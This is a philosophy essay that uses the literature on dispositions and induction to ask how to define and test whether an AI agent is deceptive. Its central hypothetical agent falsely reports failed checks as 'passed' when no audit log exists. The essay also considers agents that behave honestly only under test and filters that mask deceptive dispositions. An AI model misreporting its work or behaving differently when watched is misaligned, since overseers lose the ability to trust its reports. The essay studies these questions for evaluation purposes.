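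Goodman's own solution is that "green" is better *entrenched* than "grue", meaning that people have used it, or words for the same things, in many more past predictions (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Nelson Goodman*). When two hypotheses have equally good records, he prefers the one with the better entrenched word. Kahane argues in *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* (Cambridge University Press, online 2022) that this does not solve the riddle. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), which applies the riddle to machine learning, notes that entrenchment might reflect only a historical accident. Perhaps green things strike us as alike because recognising them was useful to our ancestors. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, treats the riddle as part of the general problem of how scientists choose between models,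 and argues that the hypotheses we may project are the best models scientists currently have.

Entrenchment is probably a worse guide to AI systems than to emeralds, because people developed their sense of which situations are alike by dealing with objects, animals and other people. A task with a log and the same task without one may look nearly identical to an evaluator, but the difference could greatly affect how a trained system behaves. Suppose that during training, raters checked reports against the log when there was one and trusted the reports when there wasn't. False reports of "passed" would then have earned high ratings only when there was no log. We should expect this training to produce roughly the log-dependent policy, so that policy is not contrived. We can see this from the training records without asking what the agent believes.

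In a more everyday pair of examples from Goodman, finding that one piece of copper conducts electricity makes it more credible that other pieces do, but finding that one man in a lecture room is a third son doesn't make it more credible that the other men are. Goodman calls the hypothesis about copper *lawlike* and the one about the men accidental. Only lawlike hypotheses gain support from their instances, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that only they support counterfactuals. If the thing in my hand were copper, it would conduct electricity, but a stranger wouldn't become a third son by walking into the room.

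A test record is like the copper example if the agent's truthful reports come from something it carries from task to task, and like the third sons example if they come from something about the tests, such as the log. We can't tell which case applies from the number of truthful reports.

Evidence about other systems can help. Goodman considers the proposal that we trust the hypothesis about copper because we have found other materials to be uniform in conductivity. Similarly, a developer could point out that every earlier agent reported in the same way with and without a log. But the developer must then decide which earlier agents belong in the same class as the new one, for instance those with the same architecture or those with similar training. Goodman objects that choosing the right classes is the original problem again. Reducing the problem to this choice is still progress for a developer,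 because researchers can investigate which kinds of training produce similar agents.

### Carnap on things that nobody has tested

Goodman's riddle concerns evidence, whereas Carnap's difficulty with dispositions concerned what words like "soluble" mean. In *Testability and Meaning*, Carnap first considers defining a soluble thing as one that dissolves whenever anyone puts it into water. His counterexample is a wooden match that he burnt completely the day before. Nobody ever put the match into water, so in the logic Carnap was using, it is automatically true that the match dissolves whenever anyone does. The definition therefore counts the match as soluble, although wood is not.

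The same definition would give absurd results for the reporting agent. If the agent never works without a log, it is automatically true that whenever it works without one, it misreports, and also that it reports truthfully.

Carnap therefore replaced the definition with the rule that leaves a dry sugar lump unclassified, which he called a *reduction sentence*:

$$W(x,t) \rightarrow \bigl(S(x) \leftrightarrow D(x,t)\bigr)$$

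Here $W(x,t)$ means that someone puts $x$ into water at time $t$, $D(x,t)$ means that $x$ dissolves at $t$, and $S(x)$ means that $x$ is soluble.

Things that nobody has put into water form a "region of indeterminateness", which Carnap thought scientists could shrink by adding laws. One such law is that two bodies of the same substance are either both soluble or both insoluble. Other pieces of wood have failed to dissolve, so by this law the burnt match is not soluble either. But if nobody has ever put any piece of a substance into water, the law doesn't determine whether that substance is soluble.

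AI systems fit this scheme fairly well. Copies of a model are more alike than two pieces of wood, so if one copy of the agent has worked without a log, its reports are good evidence of how the other copies would report without one. A newly trained model is more like a new substance that has never been put in water. To classify it, the developer needs a law that links it to other models.

A definition could instead stipulate that every untested thing is soluble, or that every untested thing is insoluble. Carnap rejected both options because scientists want to leave such questions open until they learn more. Treating an agent as unsafe until someone has tested it may be a sensible rule for a developer's decisions. But a definition that counted every untested agent as deceptive would imply that an agent could stop being deceptive just by being tested.

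Carnap's account supports premise 3, because it extends a disposition word to untested cases only through a further law. But few philosophers would now accept the premise in that form. On the simple conditional analysis, the dry sugar lump is soluble because it would dissolve if someone put it into water, whether or not anyone has a law that implies this. Likewise, there can be a fact about what the agent would write without a log, even if nobody knows it.

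We need a rule for projecting from test results to find out whether the agent would write "passed" if no log existed, but we can understand the claim that it would without having such a rule. If evaluators could predict the agent's reports only by attributing beliefs to it, their method would be mentalistic, but the definition might still mention only logs and reports. To show that the definition is mentalistic too, the objection has to show that beliefs or goals are needed to say which situations and behaviours the definition covers.

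### The same problem with a glass

All of these difficulties also arise for a glass that nobody has ever struck. Its manufacturer needs to know how it will respond to blows that nobody has tried. Past breakages fit the hypothesis that such glasses break when struck, but also the hypothesis that they will stop doing so at the end of this year. To choose between the two, the manufacturer needs a rule for extending past results to new cases. We rely on what we know about the material, and nothing in it suggests that it will change in January. Nobody concludes from these difficulties that calling the glass "fragile" attributes beliefs or desires to it.

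Goodman wrote that the problem of dispositions "looks suspiciously like" the problem of induction, and held that both are about when we may go from a given set of cases to a wider one. If premises 1 to 3 were enough to show that "deceptive" involves a claim about a mind, they would show the same about "fragile", which is absurd.

A defender of the objection could fairly reply that the glass is too easy a case. People have broken many glasses and know a good deal about why they break, so the alternative hypothesis about January is far-fetched, while the log-dependent policy is a realistic worry. But induction can also be hard for things without minds. Suppose a car's software reduces its emissions whenever the wheels turn while the steering wheel stays still, as happens on a laboratory test bench. The car passes every laboratory test and pollutes heavily on the road. Engineers could discover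 this by reading the software or measuring the exhaust during a drive. The car's designers may have intended to cheat, but nobody needs to attribute that intention to the car to predict what it will emit.

Marcus Arvan draws a much stronger conclusion from the limits of testing in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*. He claims to have proved that we can never know whether a language model has learned a misaligned interpretation of its goals until it misbehaves. He thinks safety testing can at best create an illusion that the problem has gone away. He is right if knowledge requires ruling out every other pattern that fits past behavior, but by that standard we also don't know that the next glass we drop will break.

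Goodman thought it was a mistake to ask induction for guarantees. He held that a prediction is justified if it follows rules that fit the inductive inferences we accept, and that we revise the rules and the inferences in light of each other. By that standard, the fact that a policy fits the test record is no reason by itself to expect the agent to follow it. The log-dependent policy deserves attention because every test had a log and training might have rewarded false reports when there was no log. This suggests that the developer should next test the agent without a log and examine how its training reports were rated.

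Premises 1 to 3 are therefore true, but they describe ordinary induction, so the objection depends on premise 4. Its defenders need to identify a relevant difference between deception and fragility. One candidate is that blows to a glass are physically similar, whereas the situations in which an agent might mislead someone may have in common only that misleading someone would serve the agent's goals. The audit log example makes the problem look easier than it may be, because anyone can check whether a log exists without knowing what the agent wants.

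## When does behaviour fail to match the underlying disposition?

Suppose the developer now runs the reporting agent without an audit log. A check fails, and the agent writes "failed". According to the simple conditional analysis, which Ryle, Goodman and Quine endorsed, the agent is disposed to write "passed" about an unlogged failure (a failed check with no audit log) exactly when it would write "passed" if an unlogged failure occurred. If this analysis were correct, the agent's report of "failed" would be close to proof that it is not disposed to misreport such failures.

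The words "exactly when" combine two claims, that an agent with the disposition would write "passed" and that an agent that would write "passed" has the disposition. Philosophers have proposed counterexamples to both. If they work, whether a thing has a disposition depends on more than what it would do. A defender of the generalisation objection could suggest that, for deception, it also depends on what the agent believes or wants.

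Because of chance, a disposition does not guarantee the matching behaviour. Hájek, in *Minkish dispositions*, argues that a glass with a 90% chance of breaking when struck is disposed to break, although it is false that it *would* break, since it might survive. Some philosophers answer that there is a fact about what the glass would do, even if nobody can find it out. Hájek replies that we can strike the glass and see. If it survives, then it was false that it would break, but the glass was still fragile and survived by luck. Likewise, an agent that writes "passed" for about 90% of unlogged failures has about a 10% chance of not doing so in a single test.

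The word "tends" in the claim about the agent already allows for chance. Finks, masks and mimics are harder to deal with because they can change how often the behaviour occurs.

### Finks

In 1994, C. B. Martin published the best-known counterexample to the claim that a thing has a disposition if it would show the matching behaviour when tested. A wire is live if it is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. Martin imagines a dead wire attached to a machine, the *electro-fink*, which detects when a conductor touches the wire and makes the wire live for as long as the contact lasts. The wire would therefore conduct electricity if a conductor touched it, even though it is dead while nothing is touching it.

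Martin then sets the machine to a *reverse cycle*. The wire starts out live, and the machine makes it dead whenever a conductor touches it. Before it is touched, the wire is disposed to conduct electricity, but it would not do so if a conductor touched it. This is a counterexample to the claim that a thing with a disposition would show the matching behaviour if it were tested.

Lewis (1997) argues in *Finkish Dispositions* that the case doesn't depend on Martin's machine reacting instantly, which might seem like a trick. A fast circuit breaker is enough if the effect takes some time, as electrocution does. *Unfinkable dispositions* gives an everyday case, in which someone would douse a flammable object with water before it could catch fire.

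An AI agent may take dozens of steps between a failed check and its report, which leaves time for something to change the agent. Suppose a monitoring program detects any unlogged failure and immediately updates the agent to a version that reports truthfully. Before the update, the agent is disposed to write "passed", but it would never do so, because every unlogged failure triggers the update. This is the electro-fink's reverse cycle. A program that instead updated a truthful agent to a version that misreports would be like the electro-fink in its original setting.

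An evaluation could have a similar effect by accident. Suppose the agent has noted from earlier tasks that reports ending in "passed" get higher ratings, and because of this note it misreports unlogged failures to customers. The evaluators' software clears the agent's notes before each test, so the agent writes "failed" when tested. If the software instead loaded sample notes that led a truthful agent to misreport, the developer would get a false alarm.

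The cleared notes differ from Martin's case because the evaluation, not the failed check itself, triggers the change. The agent would therefore still misreport to a customer, but not if the evaluators tested it. This difference matters for safety because the harm occurs in real use and the tests don't detect it.

Literal finks are probably rare in AI systems that run on fixed weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training. A test does not alter these weights, so any disposition they give the model remains during the test. Clearing the notes is a fink only if we count the notes as part of the agent; if the agent is only the weights, it is a change in the agent's circumstances.

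Some philosophers reject the usual verdict on finks. In an example from Lewis, a sorcerer has resolved to use magic to toughen his favourite glass as soon as anything strikes it. Lewis holds that the glass is still disposed to break when struck, because it is an exact duplicate of ordinary fragile glasses from the same production line. Hájek agrees that the glass is fragile, but thinks it is disposed to become sturdy when struck, not to break. He thinks it is a mistake to translate "fragile" as "disposed to break when struck".

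Hájek's view would defend the simple conditional analysis against finks, but it would not help the developer much. On this view, an agent with the monitoring program would not be disposed to write "passed" about unlogged failures, but it might still be deceptive. If someone copied its weights to a server without the program, the resulting agent would misreport.

### Masks

A mask prevents a disposition from manifesting without removing it. In *Antidotes all the way down?*, Bird (2004) calls masks antidotes, after the most familiar example. Arsenic is disposed to kill whoever swallows it, but it may not kill someone who has taken the drug dimercaprol, even though the arsenic itself has not changed. Similarly, in an example from Mark Johnston, packing material would stop a fragile glass from breaking if someone struck it. Both cases are counterexamples to the claim that something with a disposition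 would manifest it whenever the triggering conditions occurred.

Bird illustrates the difference between finks and masks with an irascible man who thinks anger is a sin. If he takes a fast-acting drug that makes him placid whenever someone provokes him, he temporarily loses his irascibility, so the drug acts as a fink. If he bites his tongue, he stays irascible but doesn't show it, which is closer to a mask.

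For the reporting agent, the mask could be an output filter. This separate program compares each report with the result of the check and changes a false "passed" to "failed" before the reader sees it. Whether the filter masks the disposition depends on which manifestation we have chosen. It masks a disposition to mislead the reader, because it prevents her false belief, but not a disposition to *write* "passed", because the agent still writes it. An evaluator can therefore see the false "passed" by reading the reports before they are filtered.

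Safety engineers deliberately mask dispositions. Schrenk's *Antidotes for Dispositional Essentialism* recounts Bird's example of a uranium pile that is above critical mass and disposed to undergo a catastrophic chain reaction. If radioactivity rises, a safety mechanism pushes boron rods into the pile to absorb the radiation. The pile does not blow up, but this does not show that removing the rods would be safe.

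The developer also has to decide whether its claim is about the agent or about the agent together with its filter. Turyn, in *On dispositional masks*, makes this distinction for a glass in bubble wrap. The glass is disposed to break when dropped, but the wrapped package is not. If customers can reach the agent only through the filter, the developer might reasonably base its release decision on the agent and filter together. If they can remove the filter, the developer needs to know what the agent is disposed to do without it.

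Turyn adds that a mask may only make the manifestation less likely. Suppose the agent writes "passed" for about half of all unlogged failures, and the filter catches 90% of these false reports. Readers then get a false report on about 5% of unlogged failures, the same rate they would see from an unfiltered agent that misreports only 5% of them. But if the developer switched off the filter, the first agent's rate would rise to about 50%, so the rate readers see is a poor guide to what the agent would do without its safeguards.

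Finks and masks also lead to different predictions. The monitoring program has changed the agent itself, so the agent will keep reporting truthfully after the program is removed, unless someone undoes the update. A filtered agent will go back to misleading readers as soon as the filter is removed.

These examples all involve something outside the agent. It is less clear that an agent could mask its own dispositions. Handfield and Bird argue in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks* that relatively permanent interference from within a person cannot be treated as masking. Masking is not needed to explain an agent that recognises tests and reports truthfully only in them. Such an agent is disposed to misreport outside tests, just as the log-dependent policy in the earlier example produces false reports only when there is no log.

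### Mimics

In a story that Lewis credits to Daniel Nolan, a styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck. The Hater of Styrofoam is nearby, and whenever he hears the sound, he comes and tears the dish apart. The dish would end up broken if someone struck it, but it does not seem fragile. This is a counterexample to the claim that an object has a disposition whenever it would behave in the matching way.

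An instructed role-play can look like a disposition to deceive. Suppose a trainer asks the reporting agent to play a dishonest contractor in a fraud-awareness exercise. During the exercise, the agent would write "passed" if a check failed. It doesn't follow that the agent is disposed to misreport in its ordinary work, because the instruction may be causing the false report. An evaluator can test this by running the same task without the instruction.

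Although the role-play is a mimic, it does reveal another disposition, to misreport when instructed to. That disposition is harmless in an exercise where everyone knows the contractor is fictional, but dangerous if a dishonest manager gives the instruction and sends the report to a customer.

Lewis denies that the styrofoam dish example shows anything about dispositions in general. He suggests that the word "fragile" may apply only to things that break by a certain direct and standard process, which would exclude a dish being broken by a man who hates styrofoam. Other words, such as "lethal", have no such requirement. We call HIV a lethal virus even though, in Lewis's slightly simplified account, it only disables the body's defences and other infections kill the person.

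"Deceptive" may be like "lethal", so that any reliable way of causing false beliefs is enough, or like "fragile", so that the false beliefs have to come about in a particular way. The main reason to think it is like "fragile" is that honest errors can cause false beliefs without being deceptive.

### The error condition

The *error condition* requires a definition of deception to distinguish deception from mere error. Thormann takes this to mean that the definition should not classify most typical errors as deception. In his human example, Mary's phone shows the wrong date, so she thinks it is Tuesday when it is Monday. When her friend John makes fun of her, she shows him the phone, and he comes to believe it too. Mary has caused a false belief that spares her some embarrassment, but she has made a mistake rather than deceived him.

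In Thormann's AI example, Unicode, the standard that determines which emojis exist, contains no seahorse emoji, but several internet forums claim that it does. A language model trained on those forums represents the claim as true, just as it represents Paris as the capital of France. When a user asks whether there is a seahorse emoji, the model answers yes. She asks for a source, and the model links to one of the forum posts, which convinces her.

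Under Tarsney's wording, the model's statement would count as deceptive whether or not the model was sincere, because the statement moves the user away from what she would believe under semi-ideal conditions. Under those conditions, she would have seen the real list of emojis.

Dung's wording also requires that the behaviour occur because the false beliefs serve the system's goals. Thormann therefore has to add that the model aims to please users or get positive feedback, and that backing up its answers with sources serves this goal. Even then, one could object that the model benefits from convincing the user, whether or not her belief is true. It would presumably have provided a source just as readily if the emoji existed. Whether Dung's wording includes the case depends on how strictly we read "because".

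Thormann does not present the example as a refutation, because neither Tarsney nor Dung offered a full definition of deception. Tarsney defined deceptive *statements*, and Dung defined a minimal *capability* for deception. Dung also agrees that whether a system deceives depends more on its beliefs, if it has any, than on whether the false belief serves its goals. Thormann concludes that neither wording would easily extend to *strategic* deception.

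Tarsney has a good reason not to care much about the distinction, since a persuasive system can be just as dangerous whatever its internal workings. For his purposes, "deceptive" should describe a system's effects, as "lethal" does. Thormann agrees about the danger but thinks a definition that excludes errors would identify dangerous systems with fewer false positives.

For the release decision, Tarsney is right that a reader who relies on a false report may be no better off if the error was honest. But the developer also wants to prevent the next false report, and how to do that depends on the cause. Showing the model the official emoji list should correct its answer if it is merely mistaken, but may make no difference if it says whatever gets a good rating.

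### Whether the missing element is mental

The same contrast applies to the reporting agent. Suppose a faulty script displays "passed" whenever a check fails, and the agent copies this into its report. The report would then give its reader a false belief, just as a deceptive agent's would. The developer can tell the two agents apart by repairing the script. The mistaken agent will then write "failed", whereas an agent that misreports to get a higher rating will still write "passed". We can describe this difference by what the script displays, what the agent writes and how the reader rates it, without saying what the agent believes.

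The original counterexamples also show that a mismatch between disposition and behaviour need not be explained by anything mental. In these examples, what a thing would do depends partly on machines, packing material and people who hate styrofoam, so a disposition claim is not just a prediction of behaviour. But the things that have the dispositions are wires, glasses and arsenic, which don't have minds. The live wire differs from the dead one in being connected to a generator, and the fragile glass differs from the sturdy one in its microstructure.

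Thormann argues against behavioural definitions, but his own definition doesn't require a system to have a mind. He proposes generalised versions of belief and desire, which are internal states that together guide behaviour, and he allows that a thermostat has them in a very limited form. His definition is not behavioural because it depends on these internal states, but a developer could still accept his diagnosis of the seahorse case without taking a side on whether AI systems have minds.

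Ordinary tests are still useful despite the counterexamples. Lewis thinks the simple conditional analysis is false as an analysis but true as a rough generalisation, since most fragile things do break when struck. An agent that writes "failed" in many varied tests without a log is probably not disposed to misreport unlogged failures, unless there is reason to suspect a fink or a mask. The developer can look for both, for instance by checking whether the test software clears the agent's notes and by reading the agent's reports before they reach the filter.

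A defender of the objection can still appeal to Lewis's remark about direct and standard processes. When a glass breaks, cracks spread from the blow, and we can describe that process without mentioning a mind. The defender may say that the standard process for deception is that the agent misleads someone *because it wants her to believe something false*. The faulty script shows that we can sometimes tell deception from error without mentioning what the agent wants. But in that case the developer knew what to repair because the script was the only thing that could have misled the agent.

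## Can a better account of dispositions handle these cases?

Philosophers have tried to save the link between dispositions and counterfactuals by adding to the simple conditional analysis. If the addition that worked for deception had to mention what the system believes or wants, that would support the generalisation objection. To compare the proposals, suppose the reporting agent always reports truthfully when there is an audit log, but writes "passed" for 60% of failed checks when there is none.

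### A cause inside the thing

When a glass is struck and breaks, the blow and some internal property of the glass together cause the breaking. Lewis calls this property the *causal basis* of the glass's fragility. In *Finkish Dispositions* he proposes that a thing is disposed to do M in C exactly when it has some internal property B such that, if C came about and the thing kept B for long enough, C and B would together cause it to do M.

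The words "kept B" deal with finks. On the electro-fink's reverse cycle, touching the live wire with a conductor would remove the wire's basis for conducting, but Lewis asks what would happen if the wire were touched and kept that basis. It would conduct, so it is live. A dead wire has no such basis before the test, and a basis that the machine would add later doesn't count. Similarly, an agent is still disposed to misreport even if a monitoring program would update its weights after any unlogged failure, because it would misreport if it kept its present weights.

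Lewis also requires B to include everything inside the thing that contributes to the result. A truthful agent can write the word "passed", since it does so whenever a check passes. Suppose the evaluators' software loads sample notes that lead the agent to misreport, and we count the notes as part of the agent. The agent's ability to write "passed", which it had all along, would be one cause of the false report. Without the extra requirement, this truthful agent would count as disposed to misreport.

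The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the formula does not handle masks or mimics. A packed glass would keep its molecular structure and still not break. The styrofoam dish would keep the structure that gives it its distinctive sound, and that structure would help cause its destruction. Similarly, the formula implies that an agent behind an output filter is not disposed to mislead its readers, and that an agent told to play a dishonest contractor is disposed to write "passed".

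Lewis replies that we can describe a poison as disposed to kill anyone who swallows it without the antidote. Whether we also say that it has a simpler disposition to kill, which the antidote masks, may be only "book-keeping". The Stanford Encyclopedia finds a tension between this reply and his treatment of finks, which relies on the principle that exact internal duplicates have the same dispositions. An unpacked duplicate of the packed glass is surely disposed to break when struck, so by that principle the packed glass is too.

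To apply Lewis's formula to the reporting agent, we have to say what B is in a neural network. It could be all the weights. Lewis considers a similar shortcut for the glass, on which it is fragile if it would break when struck while its whole internal character stayed the same. But such a glass could not bend or crack, so it would never break.

A network avoids this problem because its weights stay the same while its activations, the temporary numbers it computes for each input, change. But an agent that runs on fixed weights keeps them during every test, so saying that it would write "passed" if it kept its weights adds nothing to the simple conditional analysis. The added condition matters only where something would update the weights.

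Alternatively, B could be one part of the network, such as a pattern of weights that makes "passed" more likely when there is no log. This would be more useful, since a developer could look for the pattern in an untested agent, but someone would first have to identify it. The pattern would also be only part of B, because writing any report draws on the weights that handle English and report layout.

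The same disposition can have different bases in different things, so a pattern that explains one agent's false reports may be absent from another agent that misreports just as often. Lewis describes a glass that, when struck, would lose one basis for fragility and immediately gain another. It would break, but not because of the fragility it had beforehand. Likewise, an update could replace the pattern a developer was monitoring with a new one, and the false reports would continue.

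Lewis adds a physical condition. A representationalist might discover that B is a desire for high ratings, but Lewis's formula requires only that some internal property have the right effects.

In *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*, Schlosser extends the formula to masks and mimics. Schlosser asks what would happen if C came about and B, C and M were "otherwise independent", meaning connected only in that C and B would interact to bring about M. This excludes masks that C would trigger, as well as finks. To exclude mimics, Schlosser also requires C and B to bring about M directly. An iron pot with a grenade attached might explode when struck, but the blow would do this by setting off the grenade, so this does not make the pot fragile.

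On this account, an agent behind an output filter is still disposed to mislead its readers. The role-play is harder to classify, because Schlosser allows M to depend on background conditions, and an instruction to play a dishonest contractor could be either a background condition or an interference. An agent may also take dozens of steps between a failed check and its report, and someone has to decide which of those steps make the route indirect. The added ingredient is still physical, but applying it requires some judgement.

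A different causal repair helps with the agent that ends every report with "passed" out of habit. Friend (2023), in *Structural Equations and Analysis of Dispositions*, discusses an object that would rise if someone placed it in a liquid, but only because a fishing line is already pulling it upwards. It isn't buoyant, since it would rise anyway. Friend therefore requires the manifestation to depend on the stimulus, which he expresses with a *structural equation*, an equation that states how one variable depends on others. For failed checks, let $R$ be 1 if a false "passed" would earn the higher rating and 0 if it would not, and let $P$ be 1 if the agent writes "passed" and 0 if it writes "failed". The agent is disposed to misreport in response to the rating if

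$$P \Leftarrow R$$

This means the agent would write "passed" if that earned the higher rating, and would not write it otherwise. The agent with the habit lacks this disposition, although it may have others that matter just as much to its readers. The equation refers to ratings and reports, but not to anything the agent wants.

The simple version of Friend's account doesn't handle masks, so Friend adds a condition and then has to consider whether that condition makes the analysis uninformative. Critics raise the same worry about attempts to rule out all interference.

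### Ruling out interference

Choi and Gundersen think that the simple conditional analysis needs no repair. On their view, the packed glass is disposed to break when struck without the packing, not simply when struck, and it would break if struck without the packing. They build the absence of interference into the stimulus condition, so a thing is fragile exactly when it would break if struck with no fink, mask or mimic present. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that this treats all the counterexamples alike, while Lewis needs a separate device for each.

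On this approach, the reporting agent is deceptive if it would tend to write "passed" about an unlogged failure when no monitoring program, output filter or role-play instruction is in place. It would do so 60% of the time, so it probably counts as deceptive whatever safeguards the developer puts around it.

The main charge against this approach is that "unless something interferes" makes the claim empty. If anything that prevents a false report counts as interference, then so does an agent's truthfulness. Even a truthful agent would write "passed" about a failed check unless something interfered, so every agent would count as deceptive and no test could show otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives an equivalent claim about a glass, that if struck it would break unless it didn't break, which is also true of a steel bar.

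The obvious response is to list the interferences. Choi admits that this is "a nontrivial and indeed hard problem", and *On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions* argues that nobody could complete the list without using the concept of fragility to decide what belongs on it. Gundersen instead appeals to what happens in standard or sufficiently nearby environments, but does not specify which environments count. The analysis is therefore either vague or circular. Some philosophers, including Mellor, think the risk of emptiness does no harm.

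The charge is less serious for a developer than for a philosopher. A philosopher's analysis of "fragile" has to cover every possible interference, including sorcerers, but a developer needs only a list of conditions that works for one system. For the reporting agent, the list might require that no filter changes the report, nothing updates the agent during the task, the agent has the notes it would have with a customer, and nobody has told it to misreport. If the agent writes "failed" under these conditions, this counts against the claim that it is disposed to misreport.

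The developer has to write the list before testing, because otherwise anyone who dislikes a result could explain it away by adding another interference. If the list turns out to be incomplete, the developer can revise it and run the tests again. The items on the list are programs, files and instructions, and the evaluator chooses them, so the added ingredient is a choice about physical conditions.

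It would be a mistake to go further and define the disposition by one exact situation. In *On linking dispositions and conditionals* (2008), Manley and Wasserman argue that even analyses designed to avoid finks and masks face five further problems. Vetter's *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?* discusses one of these, the problem of Achilles' heels. A sturdy concrete block survives almost any fall, but breaks if it lands on one particular corner at just the right angle and force. If we defined fragility by a drop from exactly one metre onto a surface of a stated hardness, that drop might happen to break the block and leave a delicate glass intact.

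AI systems could have similar weak spots. Suppose an agent misreports only when the file it is working on has exactly 4,096 lines. An evaluator whose one standard test used a file of that length would call the agent deceptive, and one whose test used any other length would call it truthful.

### Counting cases

Manley and Wasserman propose that a thing is disposed to do M in C exactly when it would do M in a suitable proportion of *C-cases*. A C-case is a situation in which C holds, specified fully enough to include everything that could affect whether the thing does M. Very few of the possible drops would break the concrete block, while many would break the delicate glass.

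The proposal also deals with outside interference. A glass in packing material still counts as fragile because it would break in many of the cases in which something strikes it. A steel bar doesn't count as fragile, because it would survive most blows, even though a mimic would destroy it in a few cases. The proposal can also explain why one glass is more fragile than another, which is difficult for an analysis that uses a single conditional, since a conditional is either true or false.

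Chance causes a problem here, as it did for the simple conditional analysis. Vetter imagines an object that has a 99% chance of breaking in every case. The object is obviously fragile, but the proportion of cases in which it definitely *would* break is zero. Likewise, there may be no unlogged failure about which the reporting agent would definitely write "passed", even if the agent is disposed to deceive.

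Vetter solves this by specifying each case so fully that it includes the outcomes of chance events. This is easy for a language model, because a case can consist of a task and the random numbers that the program will use to pick words. Each case then has exactly one report. In 60% of the cases without a log, the reporting agent writes a false report.

The overall proportion also depends on how much weight each kind of case gets. The table compares the reporting agent with a second agent that misreports 20% of failed checks, whether or not there is a log.

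| Weight of cases with and without a log | False reports by the reporting agent | False reports by the second agent |
|---|---|---|
| 90% with, 10% without | 6% | 20% |
| 50% with, 50% without | 30% | 20% |

Neither agent changes between the two rows, but if the developer's limit is 10%, the reporting agent meets it with the first set of weights and fails it with the second. The ranking also changes, since the second agent is more deceptive than the other if fewer than a third of the cases lack a log, and less deceptive if more than a third do.

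We can't find the correct weights by counting possible cases, because there are infinitely many of each kind. Manley and Wasserman point out that some infinite sets have a natural measure. For example, there is a clear sense in which a line has fewer points between 1 and 2 metres than between 2 and 100 metres. They suggest physics or objective probabilities might supply a similar measure for possible situations, but they are doubtful. A developer could weight cases by how often they are likely to occur in real use, which is a factual estimate, or by how much harm a false report would do, which requires a value judgement.

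Someone also has to decide what proportion is "suitable", and Vetter asks, "suitable for what?" Manley and Wasserman describe Fred, who is disposed to become violent in the evening although he does so on only about a third of evenings. Vetter suggests that a typical fragile object might break in 70% of drops. If the required proportion can be almost anything, the formula can't determine much about who or what has a disposition until someone sets it. A developer can set it by considering the consequences of errors. One false report in a thousand might be acceptable for a spelling check but not for a check on a car's brakes.

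A narrower stimulus condition makes the result less sensitive to the weights. For example, the reporting agent misreports 60% of *unlogged* failures in both rows of the table. The rate could still vary with other features, such as the reader or the length of the task, so the developer can reduce this sensitivity but not remove it. The evaluator chooses both the weights and the threshold, and neither refers to the agent's mind.

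### Dropping the stimulus condition

Vetter's *Dispositions without Conditionals* proposes removing the stimulus condition. Words such as "fragile" name only a manifestation, and dictionaries define them using "can" or "easily" rather than "if". On this view, a thing is disposed to do M exactly when it does M in enough of the relevant possible situations. In these situations, the thing's internal make-up, or the part of it that is the basis of the disposition, stays the same while its surroundings vary as widely as possible.

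"Enough" can be a small proportion. Even a delicate champagne glass sits unbroken on a table or shelf in most possible situations. For some words, such as "breakable", a single situation is enough, which is why a brick is breakable but not fragile.

Vetter doesn't claim to have solved the problems of finks and masks, but requiring the surroundings to vary reduces their effect, because many of the situations don't include packing material or output filters. The same applies to mimics. A rock in front of a bulldozer can easily break, but few of the relevant situations include a bulldozer.

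"Deceptive" also names only a manifestation, so Vetter's account need not choose a few pairs of C and M to represent all the ways of misleading people. But the required proportion of situations may have to be very low. If checks fail on 10% of tasks and 10% of those failures have no log, the reporting agent writes a false "passed" on only 0.6% of tasks. Almost any language model would write one in *some* possible situation, so almost any model can deceive, just as almost any brick can break. The account thus places capability and propensity on one scale, the proportion of possible situations in which the model deceives.

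To measure the proportion, Vetter suggests using a finite set of situations chosen for their variety. She compares Ann, who gets angry every time someone shouts at her and at no other time, with Betty, who sometimes gets angry when people shout, stare, ask her to wait or serve her the wrong dessert. Even if they get angry equally often, Betty is more irascible, and it is harder to avoid making her angry.

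By this standard, the reporting agent is less deceptive than one that misreports just as often but in many kinds of situations. A developer could stop the reporting agent's false reports by providing a log for every task. But the developer would have to know that the agent misreports *when there is no log*, and Vetter's account leaves such conditions out of the description of a disposition.

Manley and Wasserman raise a related objection, that Vetter's account can't handle claims such as "John is disposed to sneeze when near flowers". She replies that philosophers largely invented this use of "disposed to". That may be right about ordinary English, but developers need claims that pair a behavior with a situation for practical reasons. Her account works better for reaching a general verdict on an agent than for deciding which safeguard it needs. The evaluator chooses the situations and the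 threshold, and the internal make-up that stays fixed is physical.

### Interference from inside

In the cases so far, something outside the agent stopped it from misreporting. Suppose the developer now trains the agent further, penalising false reports until it writes "failed" about every unlogged failure. The weights that produced the false reports are still there, but the training has added others that suppress them. The agent may still be disposed to misreport, with an internal mask, or it may have lost the disposition.

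Choi thinks a glass is not fragile if it has the structure of a fragile glass but also an internal property that would remove this structure as soon as something struck it. He contrasts this with the case of a triangle, as the Stanford Encyclopedia recounts. A triangle with an internal property that would turn it into a rectangle as soon as someone started to count its corners is still a triangle until then. Handfield and Bird take a view similar to Choi's about people's dispositions.

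Critics including Clarke and Ashwell disagree. One reason to agree with them is that internal and external interference can work in the same way. If an output filter masks an agent's disposition to mislead readers, it seems odd that the agent would lose that disposition when the developer builds an identical filter into the network.

But if we accept internal masks too readily, we will find them everywhere. Any truthful agent has some weights that enable it to write "passed" when a check passes, and others that prevent it from doing so when a check fails. Nobody would say this agent has a masked disposition to misreport. According to *Powers opposed and intrinsic finks* (2015), Choi rejects all internal finks because he sees no clear difference between the absurd cases and the plausible ones. The paper defends a middle position, on which two features of dispositional properties together explain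 when internal finks are possible.

The repaired analyses also disagree about the retrained agent:

- On Lewis's formula, it is not disposed to misreport. If an unlogged failure occurred and the agent kept the old basis, the new weights would still suppress the false report.
- On Schlosser's formula, it is disposed to misreport. An unlogged failure would trigger the suppression, so we have to imagine the case without that link, and the agent would then write "passed".
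- On Vetter's account, the answer depends on what we keep fixed. With all the weights fixed, the agent never misreports unlogged failures. With only the old basis fixed, the suppression is absent from some situations, and the agent misreports in those.

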